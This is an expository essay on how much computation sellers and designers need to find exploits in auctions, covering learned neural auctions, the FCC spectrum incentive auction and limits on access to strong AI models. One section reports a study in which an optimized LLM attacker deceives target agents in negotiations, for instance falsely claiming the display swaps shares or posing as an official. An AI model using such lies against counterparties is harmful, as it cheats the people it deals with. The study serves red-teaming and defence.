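A seller testing an auction has to search more cases than a bidder preparing for one. The seller does not yet know who will bid or what they will pay, and often has not settled on the rules. Each of these unknowns multiplies the number of cases.

### The designer's bill

Suppose the seller is choosing among 50 candidate rules. Bidders have four roles, such as established firms, newcomers, resellers and buying groups, each with different moves available. The seller does not know bidders' private values, so it draws 200 value profiles, each listing what every bidder might be willing to pay. Finding the best response for each role under each rule and profile takes 50 × 4 × 200 = 40,000 searches. At one hour per search, a single machine would need more than four and a half years.

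Once the seller has chosen a rule, 4 × 200 = 800 searches remain, which take 33 days. A bidder facing that rule has one role and one set of private values. It may want to try several guesses about its rivals, but if one search is enough, it finishes in an hour.

If the seller had only as much computing time as that bidder, each of its 800 searches would get 1/800 of the bidder's time. At that ratio, the chance of a miss under the earlier formula peaks at 99 per cent. The seller actually does better than this because the cases overlap. A trick that is profitable when a rival's value is 6 will often be profitable at 6.1 too, so the seller has many chances to find it.

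The seller can also reduce the number of searches by screening the rules first. It could test all 50 rules on 10 profiles each, which takes 2,000 searches, and then run the full 800 on the most promising rule. The total of 2,800 is about a fourteenth of the searches needed to test every rule in full. But if an exploit works in 5 per cent of profiles, a screen of ten random profiles will miss it 60 per cent of the time, and the seller may pick a rule that it would have rejected on better evidence. The full test uses 200 profiles and will almost certainly include one where that exploit works. If an exploit works in only one profile in a thousand, though, there is an 82 per cent chance that the full test will include no profile where it works.

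If a seller finds an exploit and changes the rule, the new rule may have new exploits. Testing it as thoroughly takes another 800 searches, so five repairs add 4,000 searches.

All these figures assume that the other bidders behave in a known way, such as bidding honestly. If they are looking for exploits too, the best response to them changes as they find some, and the seller has to search again against their new behaviour. Ten rounds of this would take 8,000 searches instead of 800.

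### Simulating the line-ups

Empirical game-theoretic analysis also requires the payoffs of each new strategy against the old ones. Suppose five interchangeable bidders each use one of 10 strategies. Only the number of bidders using each strategy matters, so there are 2,002 possible line-ups. With 20 strategies there are 42,504, so doubling the strategies multiplies the number of line-ups by about 21. If the bidders have different roles, it also matters who uses which strategy, and there are 100,000 line-ups with 10 strategies and 3.2 million with 20.

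Checking a proposed equilibrium takes much less computation. If all five bidders use the same strategy, an analyst needs payoffs for only 20 of the 42,504 line-ups, the proposed one and the 19 in which one bidder switches to another strategy. If all five randomise between the same two strategies, the analyst needs payoffs for 96 line-ups. But the analyst has to know which equilibrium to check, and normally learns that by solving the whole table.

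One way round this is to guess most of the table. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate a few pairs of attacker and defender strategies and train a model to predict the payoffs of the rest. They spend the simulations mainly on pairs that the estimated equilibrium uses and about which the model is unsure. They prove that wrong predictions cannot affect either player's regret, within the table, once the analyst has simulated every strategy against each strategy that the opponent uses in equilibrium. If the players have *n* and *m* strategies and use *s* and *t* of them in equilibrium, this takes

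*nt* + *ms* − *st*

pairs. For 21 strategies each, it comes to 80 of the 441 pairs if both players use two strategies in equilibrium, and 360 if both use twelve.

In their tests on a growing pool of strategies, the method used 256 simulated episodes, while filling in the whole table took 784. They measured the most that either player could still gain by switching strategies, as a share of the payoff range. On one synthetic game, this was 0.024 for the method and 0.036 for the full table, a difference that could be chance. On a version of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide soldiers among several fields, the full table did better, at 0.045 against the method's 0.082.

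Estimating payoffs precisely adds more computation than covering enough pairs of strategies. Lanier and colleagues calculate that with 30 strategies per player and noise equal to a tenth of the payoff range, certifying an equilibrium to within 0.05 takes about 512 runs per pair. Even if each player uses only two of those strategies in equilibrium, so that 116 pairs are enough, the test takes over 59,000 runs.

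They also prove a theorem about missed deviations, but it limits designers less than it seems to. Their model uses a short summary of how each strategy behaves, and two strategies can share a summary while earning very different payoffs. The theorem covers two-player games and methods that never choose at random. If such a method picks pairs using only these summaries and the payoffs simulated so far, it can miss a highly profitable strategy at any budget short of the full table. The proof places the profitable strategy in a column of the table that the method never simulated, and enlarges the table if there is no such column. In a table of fixed size, the argument therefore works only when the budget is smaller than the number of attacker strategies. With 21 strategies each, a method that begins by trying every attacker strategy once will simulate the hidden one within the first 21 of 441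 simulations. Their own method also chooses some pairs at random, which eventually defeats the construction.

A more serious problem is that regret measured within the table is only a lower bound on true regret. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021) found in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that solutions with high true regret can look almost stable on this measure. The size of the error depends on how hard the analyst searched for new strategies, and the best evidence on this comes from auctions designed by neural networks.

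### How weak searches understate regret

Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how to get the most revenue from selling one item. Nobody has a general solution for several different items, so researchers have tried to learn good auctions by trial and error. RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a neural network that takes every bidder's bid for every item and returns each bidder's chance of winning each item and what each bidder pays. Training adjusts the network to raise revenue while keeping regret low, but bidders may still gain slightly by misreporting their values. The revenue figure assumes that they report truthfully, so it means little unless the regret figure is right.

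To measure regret, the designer searches for the most profitable misreport, a set of bids that differs from the bidder's true values. The designer starts from some set of bids, calculates which small change would raise the bidder's profit fastest, makes that change and repeats. This method, called gradient ascent, can stop at a set of bids that no small change improves, even when a very different set would earn the bidder more. Designers therefore usually run it from many random starting points and keep the best result.

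RegretNet runs this search from scratch for every value profile. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction Learning as a Two-Player Game*, observed that similar profiles should have similar best misreports. Their system, ALGnet, trains a second network to predict the best misreport for any profile, so that what it learns on one case helps with the next. Training then takes less computation, but researchers still run gradient searches afterwards to measure the finished auction's regret. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, introduced RegretFormer, which uses attention layers, the components that language models are built on. They reported that it earned more revenue than RegretNet at a similar level of regret.

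*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) checked how far to trust such figures by running searches of increasing strength on ALGnet with 5 bidders and 10 items. Values for each item were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a bidder valued all ten items together at 5 on average.

| Random starts | Steps from each | Hours | Measured regret |
|---|---|---|---|
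| 300 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.00015 |
| 300 | 300 (ALGnet's default) | 9.1 | 0.00261 |
| 300 | 500 | 15.2 | 0.00481 |
| 300 | 1,000 | 31.3 | 0.00510 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 62.7 | 0.00516 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 216.9 | 0.00524 |

The three-hour search understates regret by a factor of about 35, while the search ALGnet's designers used understates it by half. A 15-hour search finds 92 per cent of the regret that a 217-hour search finds. A designer who stopped at three hours would have had no sign that so much regret remained to be found.

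Even the highest figure is only about a thousandth of what the items are worth to a bidder. ALGnet may still be unsafe for the seller, because a small gain to a bidder can come with a large loss of revenue, as it did with buyer A's single bid.

The searches also differ in design. The RegretNet paper used 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps. The ALGnet paper used 300 of each, with a step size a hundred times smaller, and the RegretFormer paper used one start and 1,000 steps. You et al. applied each search to each auction, with 3 bidders and 10 items.

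| Auction tested | Regret by RegretNet's search | By ALGnet's search | By RegretFormer's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's regret rises 28-fold when ALGnet's search replaces its own. ALGnet's search was the weakest of the three on the other two auctions, but on RegretFormer it found nearly 14 times as much regret as RegretNet's search did, with less than a twentieth of the steps. A designer who chose the search that used the most computation would have run RegretNet's and missed most of the regret. Adding computation to a search helps only if that kind of search can reach the exploit.

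Ivanov and colleagues suspected that RegretFormer's higher revenue might come from a poorer estimate of its regret, so they tested each auction with the misreports that had worked best against the others. If the original search had missed better misreports, the borrowed ones should have earned more than those it found. With 3 bidders and 10 items, RegretFormer's regret was 0.00222 on its own misreports and 0.00178 on borrowed ones, and they concluded that they had no evidence of underestimation. But the borrowed misreports came from the same kind of search, and each was optimized for a different auction, so the check had little chance of exposing a weakness that all three searches shared.

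RegretFormer may have fared so badly because it was trained to keep down only the regret that a 50-step search could find. An auction can meet that target either by leaving bidders nothing to gain from misreporting or by having profitable misreports that the search doesn't reach in 50 steps, and the training does not distinguish between the two. A human designer who keeps revising a rule until it passes the same test similarly risks ending up with profitable misreports that the test misses.

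### Searching one item at a time

A bidder who can choose among 1,000 bids for each of ten items has 10^30 possible combinations, too many to try every misreport. You et al. instead change one bid at a time and leave the others honest, which takes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 trials for each bidder and value profile.

The most a bidder can gain from a single change is a lower bound on regret, because the bidder could make only that change. With 3 bidders and 10 items, the bound for ALGnet was 0.00217 and took about five minutes to compute. ALGnet's own search had taken two hours and found regret of only 0.00156, so it had missed misreports that involve only one item.

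The gradient search then starts from promising points based on these results. With ten items, there are eleven starting points. Ten of them each contain the best misreport for one item, and the eleventh combines all ten misreports. In the auction with 5 bidders and 10 items, this search found a regret of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, while the 217-hour search found 0.00524. In auctions with two items, which are small enough for every combination on the grid to be tried, its result was within 0.00001 of the true regret.

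RegretFormer was harder to test and needed 240 further starting points, some random and some near the honest bids or the combined misreport. With 3 bidders and 10 items, its regret then rose to 0.366, 71 times the 0.00517 that its own search had found. That gives a bidder who values the whole lot at 5 a serious incentive to lie. You et al. conclude that RegretFormer probably gets its high revenue by giving up honest bidding.

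The shortcut fails when an exploit requires several changes at once. For example, the earlier auction could have three units for sale. A values each unit at 10, while B and C each want one unit and value it at 8.

| A's bids | Units A wins | Price per unit | A's profit | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| 10, 10, 0 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 24 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

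If A gives up one unit, the price stays at 8 and A loses 2. If it gives up two, no competing bid is left to set a price and A gains 4. A search that changes one bid at a time finds no profitable change, so its estimate of regret is zero. Starting a gradient search from its results doesn't help, because those results are all the honest bid, where a small change in A's bids changes neither what A wins nor what it pays. Random starting points solve the problem. If A's three bids are random numbers between 0 and 10, at least two of them are below 8 about 90 per cent of the time, and from there A's profit rises steadily as the search lowers A's losing bids to zero.

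You and colleagues acknowledge that item-by-item figures can be far too low when items interact strongly, but expect this only in auctions that badly violate honesty. A designer runs the test to find out whether an auction does that, so can't assume in advance that it doesn't. The bidders in their experiments also valued each item separately, whereas in a spectrum sale two neighbouring licences may be worth more together than apart, which gives bidders more reason to change several bids at once. The 217-hour figure used as the benchmark for large auctions is also only the best that a search found. Proving that no better misreport exists requires an exact certificate of regret.

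### Searching with language models

Gradient searches work only if the designer can write the auction as a smooth formula. Many mechanisms instead involve offers, counter-offers and messages, so a designer would have to try strategies and see what they earn. Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built such a search out of language models in *Profit is the Red Team*.

The search improves the instructions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 follows when it plays against a fixed target agent, which is one of six models. Each round generates three variants of each set of instructions, tests them all against the target, and keeps the four that earn the highest average profit. After five rounds, the search has tried at most 60 variants. Profit is the only feedback, so nobody has to list the attacks in advance or judge whether a message is deceptive.

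The four games are simple. In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 and each has a cost of 30, so a deal leaves 40 to share. In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30 and the winner pays its own bid. In the trade, a buyer who values a good at 80 negotiates with a seller whose cost is 40. In the funding game, two players must together contribute 100 to fund a project worth 70 to each of them. Players can exchange messages in all four games. The table gives the attacker's average profit before and after the search, with each average taken over 20 games.

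| Target | Bargaining | Auction | Trade | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
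| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

Profit rose in all 24 cases. The paper prints confidence intervals for these gains but centres them on the final profits, so they are little help in judging how precise the gains are. In bargaining, any profit above 40 means the target accepted a deal worse than walking away. Five of the six targets did this on average. Profit against GPT-5.2 averaged just under 40, but GPT-5.2's own average was −13.1. The two averages sum to 26, and a deal in every game would make that sum 40, so GPT-5.2 apparently refused to deal in about 7 of the 20 games and accepted very bad terms in the rest. In the funding game, GPT-OSS-120B gave away the most, paying the full 100 for a project worth 70 to it.

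Most of the successful strategies used lies or pressure. In one bargaining message, the attacker claimed that the display swapped the two shares, and that its offer of 95 to itself and 5 to the target actually gave the target 95. In the auction, it posed as an official and warned that the system would reset any bid above 3 to zero.

The "before" column matters most for a pre-launch test. Without the search, GPT-5.2 bargaining against a copy of itself earned 20.3, almost exactly an even split. A designer who had only let two strong agents play would have seen a fair outcome and stopped there. With the same rules and information, the same model earned nearly twice as much once a search had improved its instructions. A test that uses a strong agent without searching can therefore miss what a search would find. The 60 variants in this search cover one role, one pair of private values and one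 opponent, and each variant needs several games to estimate its profit. Testing more roles, values or opponents multiplies the computation.

Wang and colleagues also used the results to protect the targets. They selected the games with the worst outcomes, had the target model write short notes on its mistakes, and added the notes to its instructions. In bargaining, the average profit of GPT-OSS-120B against the same attacker rose from −25.0 to 7.0, and that of GPT-5.2 from −13.1 to 9.3. The other four models also went from a loss to a profit of between 1.6 and 5.7. All six still earned less than half of the 20 that an even split would have given them.

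That test used the attacker that had produced the notes, which is the easiest opponent for the repaired agent. The paper mentions preliminary evidence that most repaired agents also withstand an attacker that searches again, and that a minority need more rounds of repair, but it gives no figures.

The experiment tests a fixed agent and does not change the rules. A mechanism designer might respond to these findings by removing the message channel or rejecting offers below a player's declared cost, and would then need to test the new rules with participants who can all adapt. It is still unknown whether a search that works so well against one gullible opponent would find exploits in a set of rules.

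### What extra computation buys

Board games provide the clearest measurements of how playing strength grows with computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Over the range where more computation still helped, a program needed about twice its opponent's computation to win two games in three. Each extra cell of board width multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), by Neumann and Gros, found that strength grew with computation in a similarly regular way in Connect Four and Pentago.

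These rates measure how often one program beats another that learned in the same way, so they are a poor guide to how many exploits a program will find or leave open. KataGo was already superhuman when novel attacks beat it. In the learned auctions, a search with 22 times as many steps found a fourteenth as much regret. The growth with board size is probably a more useful warning for designers, since it suggests that adding a few items or bidders to a mechanism can raise the computation needed by more than a large increase in available computation will cover.

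Jones also found that ten times as much training could reduce the search needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. A similar tradeoff in auctions would help the seller, who trains an agent once and uses it in all 800 searches. Suppose a basic agent takes 100 hours to train and 15 hours per search, while a better one takes 1,000 hours to train and one hour per search. Training and all 800 searches would then take 12,100 hours with the basic agent and 1,800 hours with the better one.

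| Agent | Seller's total hours (800 searches) | Bidder's total hours (1 search) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12,100 | 115 |
| Better | 1,800 | 1,001 |

The better agent cuts the seller's bill by 85 per cent, while a bidder who needs only one search would do better with the basic agent. The seller then pays 1.8 times what the bidder would pay for an equally good agent, instead of 105 times. But if an AI company has already trained the better agent and rents it to anyone, the seller pays for 800 hours and the bidder pays for one.

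## What participants know and designers do not

In the two-unit auction, testing a range of values for *b*, the amount buyer B will pay, does not protect the seller if the range omits the true value. A seller who tries every *b* from 0 to 5 finds no exploit, but if buyer A knows that *b* is 8, it gains 6 by dropping its second bid. More simulations or a stronger agent would not have helped, because the seller never tested 8.

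The seller can be wrong about more than *b*. Suppose it tests the auction with *b* at 4 and A valuing each unit at 10, and finds that A would lose 2 by dropping its second bid. Each later row of the table changes one of the seller's assumptions and keeps the rest.

| What is true | A's profit, honest | A's profit, one bid | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller assumed | 12 | 10 | −2 |
| A's second unit is worth only 7 to it | 9 | 10 | 1 |
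| B will pay 8, and A knows it | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| A has a side contract that pays it 10 minus the auction price | 18 | 20 | 2 |

If a second unit is worth only 7 to A, A loses less by giving it up, and the exploit is profitable even though B's value is low. This is a mistake about A's own values.

A mistake about A's beliefs can be just as costly. If A wrongly thinks that B will pay 8, it drops its second bid and loses 2, but the seller still loses its revenue of 8. A's gain also depends on how much it knows. Suppose every *b* between 0 and 10 is equally likely. If A knows only that, it earns 10 on average whether it bids honestly or makes the single bid, so it has no reason to deviate. If A learns *b* before bidding, it can drop the second bid only when *b* exceeds 5 and gain 2.5 on average. A seller who knew exactly how likely each *b* is would still underestimate A's gain if it did not know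 how well informed A was.

The side contract is a bet A has made, outside the mechanism, that the price will be low. The bet makes an otherwise losing deviation profitable. A seller who knew exactly what each buyer would pay for every unit would still not know that the deviation is profitable.

### One station or several

In 2016 and 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, bought licences back from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to mobile carriers. This "incentive auction" paid stations $10.1 billion and raised $19.6 billion. In *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025) call it a triumph of market design but also show that its rules gave some owners a way to push up the price.

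The FCC's offers to stations started high and fell round by round. Each offer was a common "clock" price multiplied by the station's broadcast volume, a score based on how many people it reached and how many other stations it could interfere with. A station that refused an offer left the auction and stayed on the air, possibly on a new channel. As stations left the auction, they filled up the remaining channels. Once a station no longer fitted in those channels, the FCC stopped lowering its offer and bought the station at that price.

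For the owner of a single station, honest bidding means staying in until the offer drops below what the station is worth as a business. Leaving earlier gives up a profitable sale, and staying longer risks a sale at a loss. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design*, point out that the best an owner can get from either deviation is zero, which is also the worst it can get from honesty. This holds whatever the station is worth and whatever the owner believes about its rivals, so the designer does not need to know either. (The real auction also let stations take a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band, which weakens the argument even for owners of one station. Leyton-Brown and colleagues still assumed honest bidding, because they knew of no more realistic rule.)

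The argument fails for an owner of several stations. In an example from Doraszelski and colleagues, three stations have the same broadcast volume, and only one can stay on the air. Firm 1 owns station 1, worth 100, and station 3, worth 300. Firm 2 owns station 2, worth 500. The clock starts at 900.

| | All bid honestly | Firm 1 withholds station 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations the FCC buys | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
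| Price of each | 500 | 900 |
| Firm 1's profit | 600 | 800 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 400 |
| FCC's total payment | 1,000 | 1,800 |

With honest bidding, station 2 leaves when the price falls to 500 and takes the only channel, so the FCC buys the other two at 500. If firm 1 withholds station 3 from the start, that station takes the channel immediately and the price never falls. Firm 1 sells one fewer station but earns more. Buyer A used the same strategy as a buyer when it bought one fewer unit to lower the price.

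To decide whether to withhold, firm 1 needs some idea of what station 2 is worth. If station 2 would leave at a price *p* above 300, firm 1 earns 2*p* − 400 by being honest and 800 by withholding, so withholding is more profitable only if *p* is below 600. Doraszelski and colleagues mostly assume that owners know each other's values, but they show that the incentive to withhold also exists when owners do not.

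### What withholding cost

Doraszelski and colleagues estimated the cost from data that anyone could have bought before the auction. They valued each station at its cash flow times a multiple inferred from past station sales, or at the value of its licence and tower alone, whichever was larger. They had advertising revenue for individual stations but cash flow only for groups of stations, so they estimated each station's cash flow with a random error. This gave them 100 possible sets of values for 1,670 stations.

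For each set, they simulated the auction with honest bidding. They then let owners with several stations in one market choose whether to bid each station honestly or withhold it, and listed every equilibrium. To limit the computation, they let owners withhold in only one market at a time. The analysis still took 5.2 million simulated auctions, and 23,710 days of processor time for just one of the two spectrum targets they studied.

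At the FCC's initial target of 126 megahertz, withholding raised average payouts by 42.4 per cent, from $15.8 billion to $22.5 billion. At 84 megahertz, the amount the FCC eventually cleared, payouts rose by 13.5 per cent, from $2.48 billion to $2.81 billion. (An earlier working paper by Doraszelski and colleagues put the increase at 7.0 to 20.7 per cent.) Of the 498 stations that shared an owner with another in the same market, owners needed to withhold only about 39 at the higher target and 29 at the lower one. Owners of single stations gained almost as much in percentage terms without withholding any.

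In one simulated outcome for Philadelphia, NRJ, a private equity firm with two stations there, kept the smaller one, worth $0.23 million, out of the FCC's auction. It gave up a $40.6 million profit on that station but earned $51.8 million more on the other, so it gained about $11 million. The FCC's payments in Philadelphia rose by $539 million.

The designer could have known about this exploit. Commercial databases listed who owned which station, and 124 of the 202 markets had at least one owner with several stations. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, note that such owners could manipulate the auction and cite a 2015 paper by Nguyen and Sandholm, published before bidding began. But a simulation in which every station bids for itself cannot find the exploit, however accurate its values are. Leyton-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that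 honest bidding is not a dominant strategy for owners of several stations, but their simulations have this limitation.

The FCC could also have designed a partial fix using only public facts. Doraszelski and colleagues simulated a rule under which an owner who withholds a station must also withhold any station it owns with a higher broadcast volume. Owners could no longer hold back a minor station to raise the price of a major one. In the simulation, the rule cut the increase in payouts from 42.4 to 4.6 per cent at the higher target and from 13.5 to 3.9 per cent at the lower one. Doraszelski and colleagues did not consider whether the FCC could legally have imposed it.

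### When the estimated values are wrong

Values were much harder to get right than ownership. Doraszelski and colleagues predicted payouts of $2.8 billion at 84 megahertz, but the FCC paid $10.1 billion. They estimated that KCBS-TV in Los Angeles was worth $3,293 million, but it left the auction only when the FCC's offer had fallen to $205 million. WEDW, a public station in the New York market, left at $425 million, although they had estimated its value at $28 million.

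Some of the shortfall came from another assumption, that all 1,670 eligible stations would take part. Only 54 per cent did. With the actual participants, predicted payouts rose to $4.8 billion, still less than half the real figure, and the increase from withholding fell to 9.8 per cent. The percentage is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, but it also depends on which stations take part, and the designer does not know that in advance.

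More simulation does not correct errors like these. Leyton-Brown and colleagues used between 200 and 300 years of processor time and two models of station values. They took one model from Doraszelski and colleagues and fitted the other to the actual bids, which the FCC released two years after the auction. One question was whether the FCC had been right to use a score that reduced its offers to stations with fewer viewers. In the full version of the auction, scoring all stations equally raised costs by nearly 50 per cent under the first model and lowered them by 12 per cent under the second. More simulations would make both figures more precise, but the designer still would not know which model to believe.

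### Positions in a linked market

Television markets are linked because stations in neighbouring areas can interfere with each other. If a station in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, stays on the air, it can take up a channel that a Philadelphia station would need, which raises the price the FCC pays in Philadelphia. NRJ owned a station in Harrisburg as well as its two in Philadelphia. When Doraszelski and colleagues simulated NRJ bidding strategically with all three, payouts in Philadelphia rose by a further 6.3 per cent at 84 megahertz. Twelve of the 18 owners in Philadelphia held other licences in the surrounding region, but simulating all their combined strategies would have taken too much computation. A designer who tested each market separately would miss all of these cross-market strategies.

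NRJ was one of three private equity firms that bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015, after the FCC proposed the auction. The table shows what they paid and received, in millions of dollars.

| Firm | Stations bought | Price paid | Sold in the auction | Profit on these | Sold soon afterwards | Loss on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRJ | 15 | 245.3 | 7 | 527.2 | 7 | 3.5 |
| OTA | 23 | 78.7 | 10 | 402.0 | 12 | 1.6 |
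| LocusPoint | 10 | 55.9 | 2 | 8.8 | 7 | 19.4 |

The firms kept more than half of their stations and then sold nearly all of those at a loss, which would be odd if they had only wanted to resell stations to the FCC. Withholding would explain this, but an owner might also keep a station because the offer fell too low. We also cannot tell from the sales figures alone how much of the profit came from links between markets.

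Doraszelski and colleagues do not accuse the firms of breaking any rule. The auction allowed owners to keep a station off the market, and the FCC had welcomed outside investors because it thought them more willing to sell than "sentimental" owners. Its ownership rules limited how many stations a firm could hold in one local market, but they were written to prevent market power in advertising. They exempted low-power stations, which made up 33 of the 48, and did not count stations in Harrisburg and Philadelphia toward the same limit.

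### Testing a wider range

The simplest remedy for a wrong guess about *b* is to test every value it could take. A seller who tries *b* from 0 to 10 will find A's single bid and must then choose a minimum price. To keep A honest, that price has to be at least 2*b* − 10, which is 2 if *b* can be as high as 6, 6 if it can reach 8, and 10 if it can reach 10. But at a minimum of 10, the seller sells nothing if A values the units at 7. To weigh that risk against the exploit, the seller needs to know how likely each value is.

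With many items, a wide range of values is also too large to test in full, so the designer has to use a coarse grid. *Automated Mechanism Design* (Curry, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers compute mechanisms, explains that a rule computed on such a grid can let bidders gain by lying when their values fall between grid points.

Bidders' values have plausible limits, but their side contracts may not. If a contract pays A *h* for every 1 the auction price falls, A's gain from dropping the second bid is 2*b* − 10 + *hb*. With *h* at 8, A gains whenever *b* exceeds 1. The seller would have to guess how large a side contract A could make, and with whom. The seller might do better to require bidders to disclose such contracts, as the Shelter Check proposal would require taxpayers to disclose strategies found with private AI tools.

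### Inferring values from past bids

When the same participants return many times, a designer can infer something about their values from their bids. The usual method assumes that everyone is already playing a best response. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers who bid for places beside search results, and assumes only that each one learns to do about as well over time as if it had always placed the best single bid.

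Suppose an advertiser has used a medium bid for a month. The platform has a record of every rival's bid, so it can work out what a lower or higher bid would have brought the advertiser.

| Bid | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | $20 |
| Medium (used) | 100 | $100 |
| High | 150 | $250 |

If a click is worth *v* dollars to the advertiser, the medium bid earned the advertiser 100*v* − 100. This matches or beats the low bid's 50*v* − 20 only if *v* is at least 1.60, and the high bid's 150*v* − 250 only if *v* is at most 3.00. If the platform assumes the advertiser may have earned up to $10 less than the best bid would have, the range widens to between 1.40 and 3.20. The method therefore gives a set of possible values, which grows as the platform assumes less skill. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that the estimated set approaches the true one as data accumulates. Under their weakest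 smoothness condition, using eight times as many auctions roughly halves the error.

A study of data from Microsoft's search advertising found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40 per cent below their value. Bids were close to optimal for some listings but far from it for a large share, apparently because the advertisers were still learning. A designer who took the bids at face value, or assumed they were best responses, would have misjudged many of them.

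The method represents each advertiser's value as one number that stays fixed over the period. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the idea to agents with several private values. A seller would need this extension for a buyer like A, who may value a second unit less than the first. But the platform cannot tell from bids alone why a bidder values an outcome. If an advertiser also profits when a rival has to pay more, the platform could mistake this for a higher value per click.

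Participants may also react to being studied. Balcan and colleagues note that auctions in which honesty is optimal for a single sale generally lose this property when the buyer or seller running them uses the bids to set the terms of later auctions. A bidder who expects this has a reason to hide its value now. The FCC had no history to learn from for the incentive auction, because it had never held one. Even afterwards, the released bids gave only upper and lower bounds on what stations were worth, and most of these bounds were loose.

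### Estimating incentives from samples

A designer may not need to know each participant's value if it has a good sample of the values that participants tend to have. Balcan and colleagues show how to use such a sample to estimate how much anyone could gain by lying. The designer picks a grid of possible values and pairs them up, treating one value in each pair as a participant's true value and the other as its false report. For each pair, it calculates how much the participant would gain from the lie against the rivals in each sampled case, then averages those gains. The estimate is the largest of these averages.

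The hard part is proving that the grid does not miss a much larger gain between its points. A tiny change in a bid can change who wins, so profits jump. Balcan and colleagues prove that the jumps are spread out enough for a fine grid to work, provided that values do not bunch too tightly. For uniform-price auctions, the family that includes the two-unit auction, with *n* bidders, *m* units and *N* samples, the estimate differs from the true figure by at most about

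(*nm*² + 1/κ) / √*N*,

where κ is a ceiling on how densely values can bunch, and profits are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bound holds with high probability and leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, so it is better for showing how the need for data grows than for setting a sample size. If those factors were 1 and κ were 1, an error of 0.05 would take 32,400 samples with two bidders and two units, and about 100 million with five bidders and ten units. Halving the error always takes four times as many samples.

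The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent draws from the true distribution of values, and that one participant's value gives no information about another's. The samples must also be of values rather than bids, which differ in an auction where participants gain by lying. If the designer has samples from last year's participants and this year's are richer, the guarantee does not apply to this year's auction. Balcan and colleagues also note that no sample can reveal the worst case, since a sample may not contain it.

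The estimate averages over the rivals' values, so it applies to a participant who knows only how likely those values are, not to one who has found out what a particular rival will pay. In the earlier example, where *b* is anywhere between 0 and 10, an A that values each unit at 10 would gain nothing by this measure, but would gain 2.5 on average if it had learned *b*.

### When the designer knows more

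On advertising platforms, the designer often knows more than the participants. A search engine has almost all the data it needs to replay its auctions: every bid, every advertiser's quality score and the chance of a click in each position. An advertiser may see little beyond its own clicks and costs. Nekipelov and colleagues also note that the platform runs experiments continuously. It can try a new minimum price on a small share of searches and compare the results with the rest, whereas an advertiser can change only its own bids. Curry and colleagues cite work at Yahoo in which adjusting one parameter of its advertising auctions raised revenue by millions of dollars.

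A live experiment can reveal the effects of private values and side interests without the designer having to model them, because real participants act on what they know. But if many advertisers are still learning how to bid, as in Microsoft's data, a one-week trial may end before anyone finds the exploit.

A designer without such data can still limit what participants learn about each other. During the incentive auction, the FCC showed each station its own price and one coarse indicator, and forbade stations to communicate. This made it harder for owners to respond to each other as prices fell, but they could still base their bids on how many stations they owned.

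## Access to strong agents, and who pays for the search

The companies that develop the strongest AI agents decide who may use them and for which tasks, so a designer in late 2026 needs their permission as well as money. The cost of finding an exploit depends heavily on whether the searcher checks one mechanism or thousands.

### Who can run the strongest models

Most of the restrictions aim to prevent hacking. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the US government's request. Hours later Anthropic announced that the government had approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but restricted its full hacking ability to a limited group of testers, as Fried reported in *OpenAI to limit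 access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026). In November only a few customers whom OpenAI had vetted got access to GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised model for finding weaknesses in software and turning them into working attacks. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributes this restriction to concern that malicious users could make cyberattacks much more powerful with the model.

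Some models are unavailable to almost everyone. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it was delaying its newest model by six weeks and limiting its own employees' use of it (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

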